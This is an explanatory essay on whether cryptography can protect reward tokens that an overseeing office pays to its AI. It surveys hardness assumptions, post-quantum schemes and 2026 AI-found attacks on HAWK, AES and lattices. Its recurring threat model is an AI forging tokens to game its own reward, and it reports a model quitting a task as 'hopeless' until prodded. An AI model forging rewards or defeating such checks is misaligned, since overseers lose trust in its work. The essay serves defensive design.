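Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to make tokens safe. It would show that some cases of some problem are hard, but the office needs the cases it draws at random to be hard, and it needs to know their answers. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. He imagined a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate a pupil, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. Much like the office, the teacher needs problems that Gauss can't solve but whose answers the teacher can reveal.

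In *Algorithmica*, P equals NP, or something close to that is true. Gauss can find any answer the teacher could show to be right, and the AI can forge any numerical token it can check.

In *Heuristica*, some problems in NP are hard, but hard cases are so rare that finding one takes about as long as solving it. The office draws its keys at random, so the AI could nearly always work them out. Publicly checkable tokens fail here too.

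In *Pessiland*, the office can easily generate hard problems, but not together with their answers. It could publish a puzzle that the AI couldn't solve, but the office couldn't solve it either, so it would have no token to hand out. A one-way function would fix this, since the office could choose a secret x and publish f(x), but Pessiland has no one-way functions.

In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption, which lets strangers send one another secret messages, does not. Reward tokens can still exist, because the office can publish hashes of secret numbers and, by Rompel's theorem, sign messages. Its employees would have to collect keys for private communication in person, because two people who share no secret couldn't agree on one over a line the AI was tapping.

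In *Cryptomania*, public-key encryption exists as well. The office can do everything it could in Minicrypt and can also encrypt a token so that only one recipient can read it.

Private lists of random numbers work in all five worlds. Publicly checkable tokens need Minicrypt or better, which is less than most online security needs. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Rudich showed that the usual kinds of construction can't turn a one-way function into a way for strangers to agree on a secret key, which is strong evidence that the difference matters. Ralph Merkle had found a partial solution, in which two people each do n steps of work and an eavesdropper has to do about n². Boaz Barak and Mahmoody later proved that no method can do better if it relies only on a random function. A larger advantage over the eavesdropper requires a problem with more mathematical structure, which attackers can often exploit.

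One assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the exponential-time hypothesis, has failed. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that this is false. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he thought it safe to accept the result, though he had not checked the proof. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't put us in Algorithmica.

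### Which problems give an attacker the most to work with?

Cryptographers use several families of problems, which differ in how much mathematical structure connects the public information to the secret. More structure can make keys and signatures smaller, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit.

| Family | Example | Pattern an attacker might exploit | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
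| Factoring and elliptic curves | ECDSA signatures | Cycles of repeated multiplication or addition | In wide use, but a large quantum computer would break it |
| Isogenies | SQIsign signatures | Maps between elliptic curves | Candidate for a US standard; a related scheme, SIKE, failed in 2022 |
| Multivariate equations | MAYO signatures | A hidden way to make the equations easy | Candidate for a US standard; a related scheme, Rainbow, failed in 2022 |
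| Structured lattices | ML-DSA signatures | Equations that are shifted copies of one another | US standard with no practical break, but a new quantum attack weakens its theoretical support |
| Unstructured lattices | FrodoKEM encryption | Only the approximate equations themselves | No practical break of the current version |
| Hash functions | SLH-DSA signatures | None that designers know of | US standard with no practical break |

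Shor's algorithm exploits cycles in the remainders of successive powers. The public number in the simplified RSA scheme is 33. Dividing the successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, after which the sequence repeats. The cycle has length 10, and the remainder halfway through it is 23. Subtracting 1 from 23 gives 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and adding 1 gives 24, which shares the factor 3. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case the attacker tries another.

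For a number hundreds of digits long, the cycle is too long to write out. A quantum computer can work on a vast number of powers at once and make them interfere so that a measurement reveals the cycle's length. A version of this method finds the secret keys of elliptic-curve schemes, which rely on repeatedly adding points on a curve.

The estimated size of the necessary quantum computer has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take eight hours on 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week. In March 2026 a team at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. All three estimates include the qubits needed for error correction. The office should treat signatures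 from this family as temporary, especially if its tokens are meant to keep their value for decades.

The secret in an isogeny scheme is a walk through an enormous network. Each node in the network is an elliptic curve, and each link is a map between two curves, called an isogeny. Even a fairly short walk ends at a curve that looks random, so publishing that curve seems to reveal nothing about the walk. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key using such walks, and their method became the basis of SIKE. To arrive at the same key, each person also had to publish where their walk had sent certain points on the starting curve.

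In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points to find the secret. The attack took an hour on a laptop, and others soon cut that to minutes, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). Earlier that month, NIST had kept SIKE as one of four candidates for further study. "It came out of the blue," said Dustin Moody, who helped lead NIST's programme. SQIsign doesn't publish the same kind of points. NIST advanced it to a third round of evaluation in May 2026, according to security consultant Marin Ivezic's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

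In a multivariate scheme, the public key is a list of quadratic equations and a signature is a solution to them. Solving such equations is as hard as any problem in NP in the worst case, but this doesn't guarantee that the office's equations are hard, because the office must choose ones it can solve with a secret shortcut. In one design, it divides the unknowns into "oil" and "vinegar" and never multiplies two oil unknowns together. Once the vinegar values are chosen, the equations are easy to solve for the oil. For example, setting v = 2 in 3v² + 2vo + o = 5 leaves 12 + 5o = 5. The office then disguises the equations by mixing the unknowns. Rainbow used several layers of these equations, and in 2022 Ward Beullens exploited the layers to recover a secret key in a weekend on a laptop. MAYO, which is also in NIST's third round, uses a variant of the design without those layers.

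Lattice schemes usually rely on equations that are only approximately true. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and only remainders after division by 17 count. The office might compute 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, take the remainder 7, add a small error and publish 8. Without the errors, two such equations would usually be enough to find the secret with school algebra. When there are errors and hundreds of unknowns, the best known attacks on unstructured lattices take exponential time.

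A random set of 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 coefficients. In a structured lattice, each row of coefficients after the first is the previous row shifted by one place, with the coefficient that falls off the end moved to the start and its sign flipped, so 256 numbers describe the whole set. ML-DSA combines several such blocks.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. But as the blocks got larger, the time to break them would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve soon. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions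 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now but says that cryptographers should reassess its strength.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, which the Review Group considers meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. But older kinds of attack are still improving. In *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein cites a 2010 estimate that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many attacks since then have each removed a few bits of security, which is why FrodoKEM uses much larger dimensions.

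Lattices also have a proof that addresses the problem of Heuristica, by showing that anyone who could break randomly chosen keys could also solve the hardest cases of a related lattice problem. But Bernstein points out that the best complete proof doesn't apply to dimensions as low as 10,000, while ML-KEM, the encryption scheme related to ML-DSA, uses dimensions no higher than 1,024. Elliptic curves have a stronger property of this kind. To find the secret s behind a public point, an attacker can choose a random number r, add r times the starting point to the public point, find s + r with a method that works on typical cases, and subtract r. So no key is much harder to find than a typical one. Shor's algorithm would still find all of them.

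### Hash functions can fail too

Designers of hash functions try to leave no pattern. SHA-256 passes its input through 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and logical operations, which are hard to describe together in any one kind of algebra. SLH-DSA builds signatures entirely from a hash function, much as Lamport's scheme does. Avoiding structure makes its signatures larger. The smallest is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA.

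In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published collisions for MD5, a hash function from 1991. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, exploited this weakness. Its makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One looked like an ordinary licensing certificate, which Microsoft's system signed automatically. The signature was also valid for the other certificate, which let Flame's makers sign software, so Flame could pass itself off as a Windows update.

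An AI that can influence what the office signs, for example by choosing the titles of its reports, could do the same if the office used MD5. SLH-DSA makes this much harder by hashing the message together with a value that the forger can't predict. The list of hashed secret numbers doesn't depend on collision resistance either. To forge one of those tokens, the AI would have to find an input that hashes to an output the office had already chosen. The best published method of doing that for MD5 still takes about 2¹²³ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing.

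### A claimed attack on lattices that did not hold up

In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 quantum algorithm helped inspire Shor's, claimed to have found a fast method for a problem closely tied to lattices, including unstructured ones (Simon 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*). This result would have been much worse for lattices than Anthropic's.

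The problem is to find a secret number s from a supply of quantum states, each an equal combination of (0, x) and (1, x + s). The number x is random, unknown and different in every state. Measuring a state directly reveals x or x + s but never both, and neither alone gives any information about s. Oded Regev had shown about two decades earlier that a fast solution would also solve important lattice problems. According to Ivezic, the best earlier algorithm, from 2005, took about 2^(√n) steps for an n-bit secret, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

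Like earlier methods, Simon's algorithm first converts each state into a simpler one with a known random number attached, called its label. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, showed that the rest of the algorithm barely depends on anything beyond the leading third of each label. They then proved that this is too little information to guess even the last bit of s noticeably better than chance, with an advantage that shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3). They also published a computer-checkable version of the proof. Bernstein (2026) read the proof as showing that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), so it can't be the fast method Simon claimed.

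Researchers had already found gaps in Simon's own proof. In *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, Guo and Yang (2026) concluded that the algorithm might not work even if Simon's four lemmas held. Ivezic reports that Simon added a note responding to Gupte and colleagues on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day. Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result as of 11 October. The Review Group's favourable view of unstructured lattices at the end of November suggests that its members don't accept Simon's claim.

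Gupte and colleagues' proof rules out a broad class of algorithms that use too little of the labels, but it doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. A superhuman forger using one of those algorithms would fail just as Simon's does. The proof is therefore better evidence than a report that some experts tried the method and failed.

### Do failed attacks only tell us about human attackers?

Most of the evidence for hardness assumptions is of that weaker kind: researchers have looked for fast attacks for decades and not found them. Suppose the office starts with a 20% suspicion that a scheme has a fast attack. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding such an attack, their failure reduces the suspicion to about 2.4%. If they had only a 30% chance, it reduces the suspicion to about 15%. How much decades of failure should reassure the office therefore depends on how good people are at finding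 attacks that exist.

The breaking of SIKE suggests that researchers can miss attacks for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo proposed their scheme. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra points weakened some variants, but for years nobody connected this weakness to Kani's theorem. An AI that had read both literatures might have done so much sooner. The published record is also incomplete. When Marc Stevens analysed the Flame malware, he found that its makers had used a form of collision attack that no public researcher had described.

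A problem's reputation can also discourage people from working on it. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks people made little progress on one conjecture because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can become self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on the problem. Anthropic says one of its models took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

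So the argument is right that human failure is weak evidence about a superhuman forger, but that evidence still has some value, and people can collect better evidence. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan said that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would increase trust in it. The Review Group wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, along with the effort spent on each. Even then, a more capable AI might succeed where today's AI failed.

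Some proofs don't depend on the attacker's ability, because they cover every algorithm of a certain type. In 1997 Victor Shoup considered programs that can add points on an elliptic curve and check whether two points are equal, but can't use the points' coordinates in any other way. Such a program gets information about the secret only when two of its results are equal. With about 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets, the chance that any given pair is equal is at most about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. After 2¹⁰⁰ steps there are fewer than 2²⁰⁰ pairs, so any such program's chance of success is below 1 in 2⁵⁶.

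A real attacker can use the coordinates, though. For older schemes that multiply ordinary numbers instead of adding points, attackers who use the numbers themselves do much better than Shoup's limit. The limit also applies only to ordinary computers. On a quantum computer, Shor's algorithm finds the secret quickly using only the operations that Shoup allowed. Proofs about idealised hash functions, such as Zalka's limit on quantum search, have a similar gap, because an attacker can examine how a real hash function works.

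The case for hash functions therefore rests on their lack of exploitable structure. Attackers usually start with weakened versions, and their progress gives designers a rough idea of the safety margin. By 2024 researchers could find practical collisions for SHA-256 when they cut it from 64 steps to 31. But MD5 also had 64 steps and no intended pattern, and Wang's team broke its collision resistance completely. People know only that they haven't found a pattern in SHA-256, and a superhuman forger might find one.

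The office can at least avoid relying on a single function. For each token, it could draw three secret numbers, publish a hash of each using a different function (SHA-256, SHA-3 and BLAKE2), and accept a claim only if it includes all three numbers. The AI would have to reverse all three functions. If each had an independent 5% chance of being reversible, the chance that all three were would be 1 in 8,000. The Review Group also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. But Ivezic warns that pairing a lattice scheme with an elliptic curve adds nothing against a quantum attack, because a machine that could break the lattice scheme could also break the elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm.

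The three failures might not be independent either. In Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland, one general method would reverse every function the office could choose. If the office thinks there is a 1% chance that we live in one of those worlds, adding more hash functions can't bring the risk below 1%.

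## What have AI systems done to hardness assumptions so far?

In the summer of 2026, researchers began to publish attacks on cryptography that AI systems had found. None of the published attacks would let an AI forge a token made with a standard hash function or signature scheme at the sizes people use. But a few succeeded where human experts had looked and failed, so they help show how strong the evidence for a scheme's security is when experts have failed to break it.

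### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK, the lattice signature scheme that survived two years of expert review, was a candidate for a US standard. Its lattice is an ordinary grid, but the public key hides this by giving only the lengths of some long, slanting steps between grid points and the angles between those steps. The secret key is a set of short steps that generates the same grid. Nobody knows a fast way to get from the long steps to the short ones when the grid has hundreds of dimensions.

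The attack uses a symmetry of the grid, meaning a movement that puts every grid point where a grid point was. On a sheet of squared paper lying at an angle, a quarter turn about a corner of a square is a symmetry, but it doesn't reveal the sheet's angle because it is the same movement however the sheet lies. A reflection is a symmetry only if the mirror line runs parallel to the grid lines or to a diagonal, so someone who found such a line would know the sheet's angle to within a few possibilities.

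HAWK's compact design gives its lattice some symmetries that are as uninformative as the quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a more informative one would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. An attacker who uses it still has to search for the key, but the search is so much faster that HAWK's keys would have to be twice as large to give the security its designers had claimed.

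Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

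For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger versions, Anthropic estimates that it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026). Both remain impractical to attack. An office that had rewarded its AI with HAWK-512 signatures would have lost 42 bits of security at once, but a counterfeiter would still have needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, more than the 2¹⁰⁰ the office wanted.

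Anyone can check the attack on HAWK-256 by running it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Mythos recovered keys that could sign for two challenge public keys in a few hours on one server. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme, because larger keys would have removed the efficiency that was its main attraction.

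Two years of human review was therefore poor evidence that HAWK was secure. The attack didn't need a new branch of mathematics, and two teams with AI systems found different ways to attack the scheme, which suggests that there were too few reviewers or they had too little time, rather than that they lacked some insight beyond human reach. A more capable system might find much subtler weaknesses. But HAWK relied on a fairly new assumption that few specialists had studied, so its failure is much weaker evidence about the hardness of problems that thousands of people have worked on for decades.

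### Ciphers with some of their rounds removed

Mythos's other main target in July was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the office might use to encrypt its vault. AES-128 has a 128-bit key and scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos improved on the best previous attack, from 2013, against a version weakened to seven rounds.

In this type of attack, known as meet-in-the-middle, the attacker prepares a huge table of patterns that could appear partway through the cipher, then works inwards from known inputs and outputs to look for a match. At one stage, the earlier method had to try 256 possible values, with a separate lookup for each. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier method.

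The attack is still useless in practice because the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ years.

The model ended its early runs with messages saying the task was hopeless, and one message called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It produced its main idea three days after the last message saying the task was hopeless. A problem's reputation can evidently lead an AI system, like a mathematician, to give up early, perhaps because the system learned that reputation from mathematicians' writing. So when an AI fails to break a scheme, the office needs to know how much effort went into the attempt.

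Anthropic says that Mythos found the attack in a week, and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They couldn't check it simply by running it, as they had with the attack on HAWK. This delay doesn't protect the office, because an AI trying to forge tokens can submit a forgery and see whether the verifier accepts it, without having to convince a reviewer.

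Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other ciphers and hash functions:

| Target | Earlier best attack | Attack found by Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ inputs and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of inputs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical, according to Anthropic |
| Salsa20 (a cipher), Poseidon and SHA-1 (hash functions) | Various | Less than 10 times better |

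Making an attack ten times faster removes only about three bits of security. Such a speedup would cut the work of reversing SHA-256 from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2²⁵³.

Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES cost about $100,000 each. They removed 26 bits of security from the smallest version of HAWK and 8 to 10 bits from a weakened version of AES. The difference fits a common view among cryptographers that public-key schemes are more vulnerable to AI than ciphers and hash functions are. A public-key scheme needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the key's owner, and people have found only a handful of problems with the right structure. The designer of a cipher or hash function can combine many messy, unrelated operations, and add more rounds if an attack comes too close to breaking it.

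LEA doesn't fit this view well. It is a messy cipher built from much the same operations as SHA-256, yet Mythos turned an impractically slow attack on 13 rounds into one that runs on a desktop. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, which still protect it. Researchers have studied LEA much less than AES, so there may have been more left to find. Anthropic expects that many other ciphers in use have also had less scrutiny than they deserve.

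Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing language models, so that others could measure this ability. Anthropic says that within a year such models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The office can use such a benchmark to notice that attackers are improving. But a model's low score wouldn't show that a cipher is secure, just as a detector's success against old forgeries doesn't show how it will do against new ones.

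### Attacks that leave the hard problem alone

A cryptographic scheme can fail even if the problem behind it is as hard as people think. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to generate many possible attacks on published cryptographic designs. They assumed most would be wrong, so each had to pass an exact calculation and a control test before a researcher decided whether the evidence amounted to a break. Eight designs failed at sizes or on claims that their designers had stated.

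One design was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which should stop people from changing a message after they have sealed it. In this scheme, a sealed commitment could be opened to any message. Another design hashed messages before signing them, and the agents found two different printable messages of equal length with the same hash. Flame's makers had exploited the same kind of weakness in MD5.

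Olejnik and Naskrecki write that every failure lay "one level above the assumption". The designers had used a hard problem in a way that exposed what it was supposed to hide, for instance by multiplying it by zero. Three other targets survived, but their guarantees are narrower than a casual reader might assume. These were research designs, and the office would presumably use a more widely examined standard. But the method is cheap to repeat on anything the office builds for itself.

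An older example shows why a proof of hardness wouldn't prevent this. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption scheme on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In the worst case, this problem is as hard as any in NP. But it is easy for a list like 2, 3, 7 and 15, where each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. To make 9, one takes the largest number that fits, 7, and then 2. The key's owner disguises the list by multiplying each number by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 31, which gives 20, 30, 8 and 26. The disguised list looks like a hard case. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to solve problems disguised this way quickly, despite the worst-case hardness of the general problem.

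### How much did the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 surprised theorists much more. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI said that its model found the proof on 16 October and that it checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The company published the proof on 26 October, and Anthropic's proof followed.

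Impagliazzo and Paturi, who introduced the exponential time hypothesis, agreed to examine OpenAI's proof against it with Ryan Williams of MIT, but warned that their involvement did not certify the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the written proof, but that this bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

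Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as 2 raised to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n),

where n is the number of variables in the formula. The hypothesis said that the power must be at least some fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction shrinks as n grows, but very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would be 66% for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, 13% for one with 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and 2% for one with 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this family gain nothing on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

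An AI could try to use such an algorithm against the office's published hashes, because a formula can describe the calculation that turns a secret number into its hash. If the formula has 100,000 variables, even an algorithm that reduced the exponent to 1% of the number of variables would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Finding the secret number by guessing takes at most 2²⁵⁶ tries, because the other variables only record intermediate results.

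Brunner and colleagues suggest that theorists fall back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is in effect that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't do that, and many of the results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

The failure matters to the office mostly as evidence about the reliability of expert opinion. Hundreds of papers had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis since 1999, and its main support was that able people believed it and had failed to refute it. The belief that one-way functions exist has the same kind of support. But the exponential-time hypothesis was a very precise claim about how fast the work must grow, so a small improvement was enough to refute it. The claim that one-way functions exist is much weaker, and the algorithms that refuted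 the hypothesis are far from refuting that claim.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an internal version of Claude. One of them contains the quantum attack on structured lattices. Ryan explains that, until then, the most practical attacks ignored the structure. The new algorithm uses it, and when the blocks are very large, this makes the lattice easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size.

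The Cryptography Incident Review Group gives the running time as n raised to a power proportional to log n, where n is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The following figures use invented constants to show how a new attack can be much faster than an older one when n is large enough, yet useless at real sizes. They assume the older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16(log₂ n)²).

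| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

In this example, the new attack overtakes the old one at a block size somewhere between 4,096 and 16,384, where neither is remotely feasible. ML-DSA uses a block size of 256. The Review Group used AI models to help reach its estimate of far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Researchers who had read the paper told NPR that the attack would also need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits.

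Also, ML-DSA's stronger versions use more blocks but keep each block's size at 256, so they don't grow in the way that helps the attack. In the Review Group's formula, the exponent also depends on a polynomial in the number of blocks. If that polynomial were the square, for example, doubling the number of blocks would quadruple the exponent.

The attack could become dangerous if somebody improved it. If 16 in the example were reduced to 1, the attack on blocks of 256 would take 2⁶⁴ steps. Nobody knows whether an improvement on that scale is possible. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM told Fortune, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, that the attack was still very far from practical, though researchers might improve it. Ryan points out that, besides the block size, the number of blocks and the size of the errors in the equations strongly affect whether an attack works. The Block's *'A complete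 nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it tried and failed to extend the method to widely used schemes, but the company also said that it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a related result, which came from a conversation with a commercially available model. The paper credits its main result to ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, and its human author checked and simplified the algorithm. The algorithm solves a relative of the problem that Daniel Simon claimed to have solved, in which the secret is a list of numbers instead of a single number. It needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean quantum states, but the known method for making them from lattice equations produces only a polynomial number. For a size of 256, the method might produce 256³ states, or about 17 million,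 when the algorithm could need 2⁶⁴. The result therefore isn't an attack on standard lattice schemes, but it could become one if someone found a way to produce more states or to make the algorithm work with fewer.

In theory, ordinary computers could also attack structured lattices in less than exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) adapts the method that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The document names ChatGPT as its writer, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, and offers the argument for mathematical review. It assumes the theorem behind the refutation is correct, and it finds no real key size at which the attack would give an advantage.

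### Results in favour of hardness

The other three Anthropic papers support the security of unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the four papers also show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Such a connection, like the reductions behind signatures, can extend confidence in a well-studied problem to a newer scheme.

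The extent of that confidence depends on how efficient the connection is. Suppose a proof converts any program that breaks a scheme in T steps into one that solves the older problem in T³ steps. If the older problem takes at least 2²⁴⁰ steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, which is too few for the office. The scheme may be much harder to break, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

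Better estimates of known attacks help in choosing key sizes, but they don't account for unknown methods. Anthropic's failure to improve on attacks against unstructured lattices is still the more telling evidence. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, another of the experts Fortune interviewed, thinks designs based on these lattices look more secure as a result.

*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that human mathematicians had not independently checked the proofs in any of the four papers when they appeared. Anthropic published Lean versions, which let a computer check each proof against a formal statement of the result. But somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, and Anthropic said that only AI models had done so. If they made an error, the computer could have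 verified a valid proof of a different theorem. Such an error would matter more to the office in the three reassuring papers than in the alarming one, because the office would lose nothing if the attack turned out to be wrong.

### Warnings without a published attack

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies added that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency nonetheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

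Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the government hasn't said what the companies found, or whether it goes beyond Anthropic's published work. There are reasons to think it does. The blogger thezvi says in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government or companies had briefed him on something important. In posts collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Prince tells people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, and suggests that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

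Anthropic's published attack would be a strange reason for such advice, since it concerns structured lattices, which most of the recommended standards use. A plausible explanation is that somebody has found a better way to attack the older schemes without a large quantum computer. According to Thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. But while the findings remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether they reduce security by three bits or sixty.

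The secrecy also makes the absence of a published attack weaker evidence that a scheme is secure. An office can normally infer from that absence that the researchers who looked for an attack failed. But if AI companies withhold the attacks they find, even for good reasons, one may already have been found. Before any of this became public, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he was virtually certain that the companies were withholding major results, and had predicted that some new algorithms would break systems in use.

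Cryptocurrency builders drew different conclusions from the published papers. The Block quotes Mert Mumtaz, who runs a company that provides services for the Solana cryptocurrency, calling the results a "nothingburger". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, considered them "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". Mumtaz is right about present key sizes, but Buterin is thinking about systems that have to last, particularly ways of computing on encrypted data. The efficient schemes for doing this rely on structured lattices, and he wants researchers to develop other foundations as a backup.

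The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake argued that the episode vindicated plans to use only hash functions for signatures, and invited others to skip lattice signatures. Hash functions can't support the encrypted computing that Buterin wants, but the office needs only signatures or a list of published hashes to pay its AI. An SLH-DSA signature would be 5,436 bytes longer than one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, which at one token a day would add about 2 megabytes of storage a year.

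## What can shared secrets and quantum physics guarantee without a hardness assumption?

An office can reward its AI with written approvals without depending on SHA-256 or any other function, as long as it checks the approvals itself. In 1981 the computer scientists Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed how to authenticate messages so that unlimited computing power doesn't help a forger. The office and the verifier share secret random numbers. The office uses them to compute a short number, the tag, for each message, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

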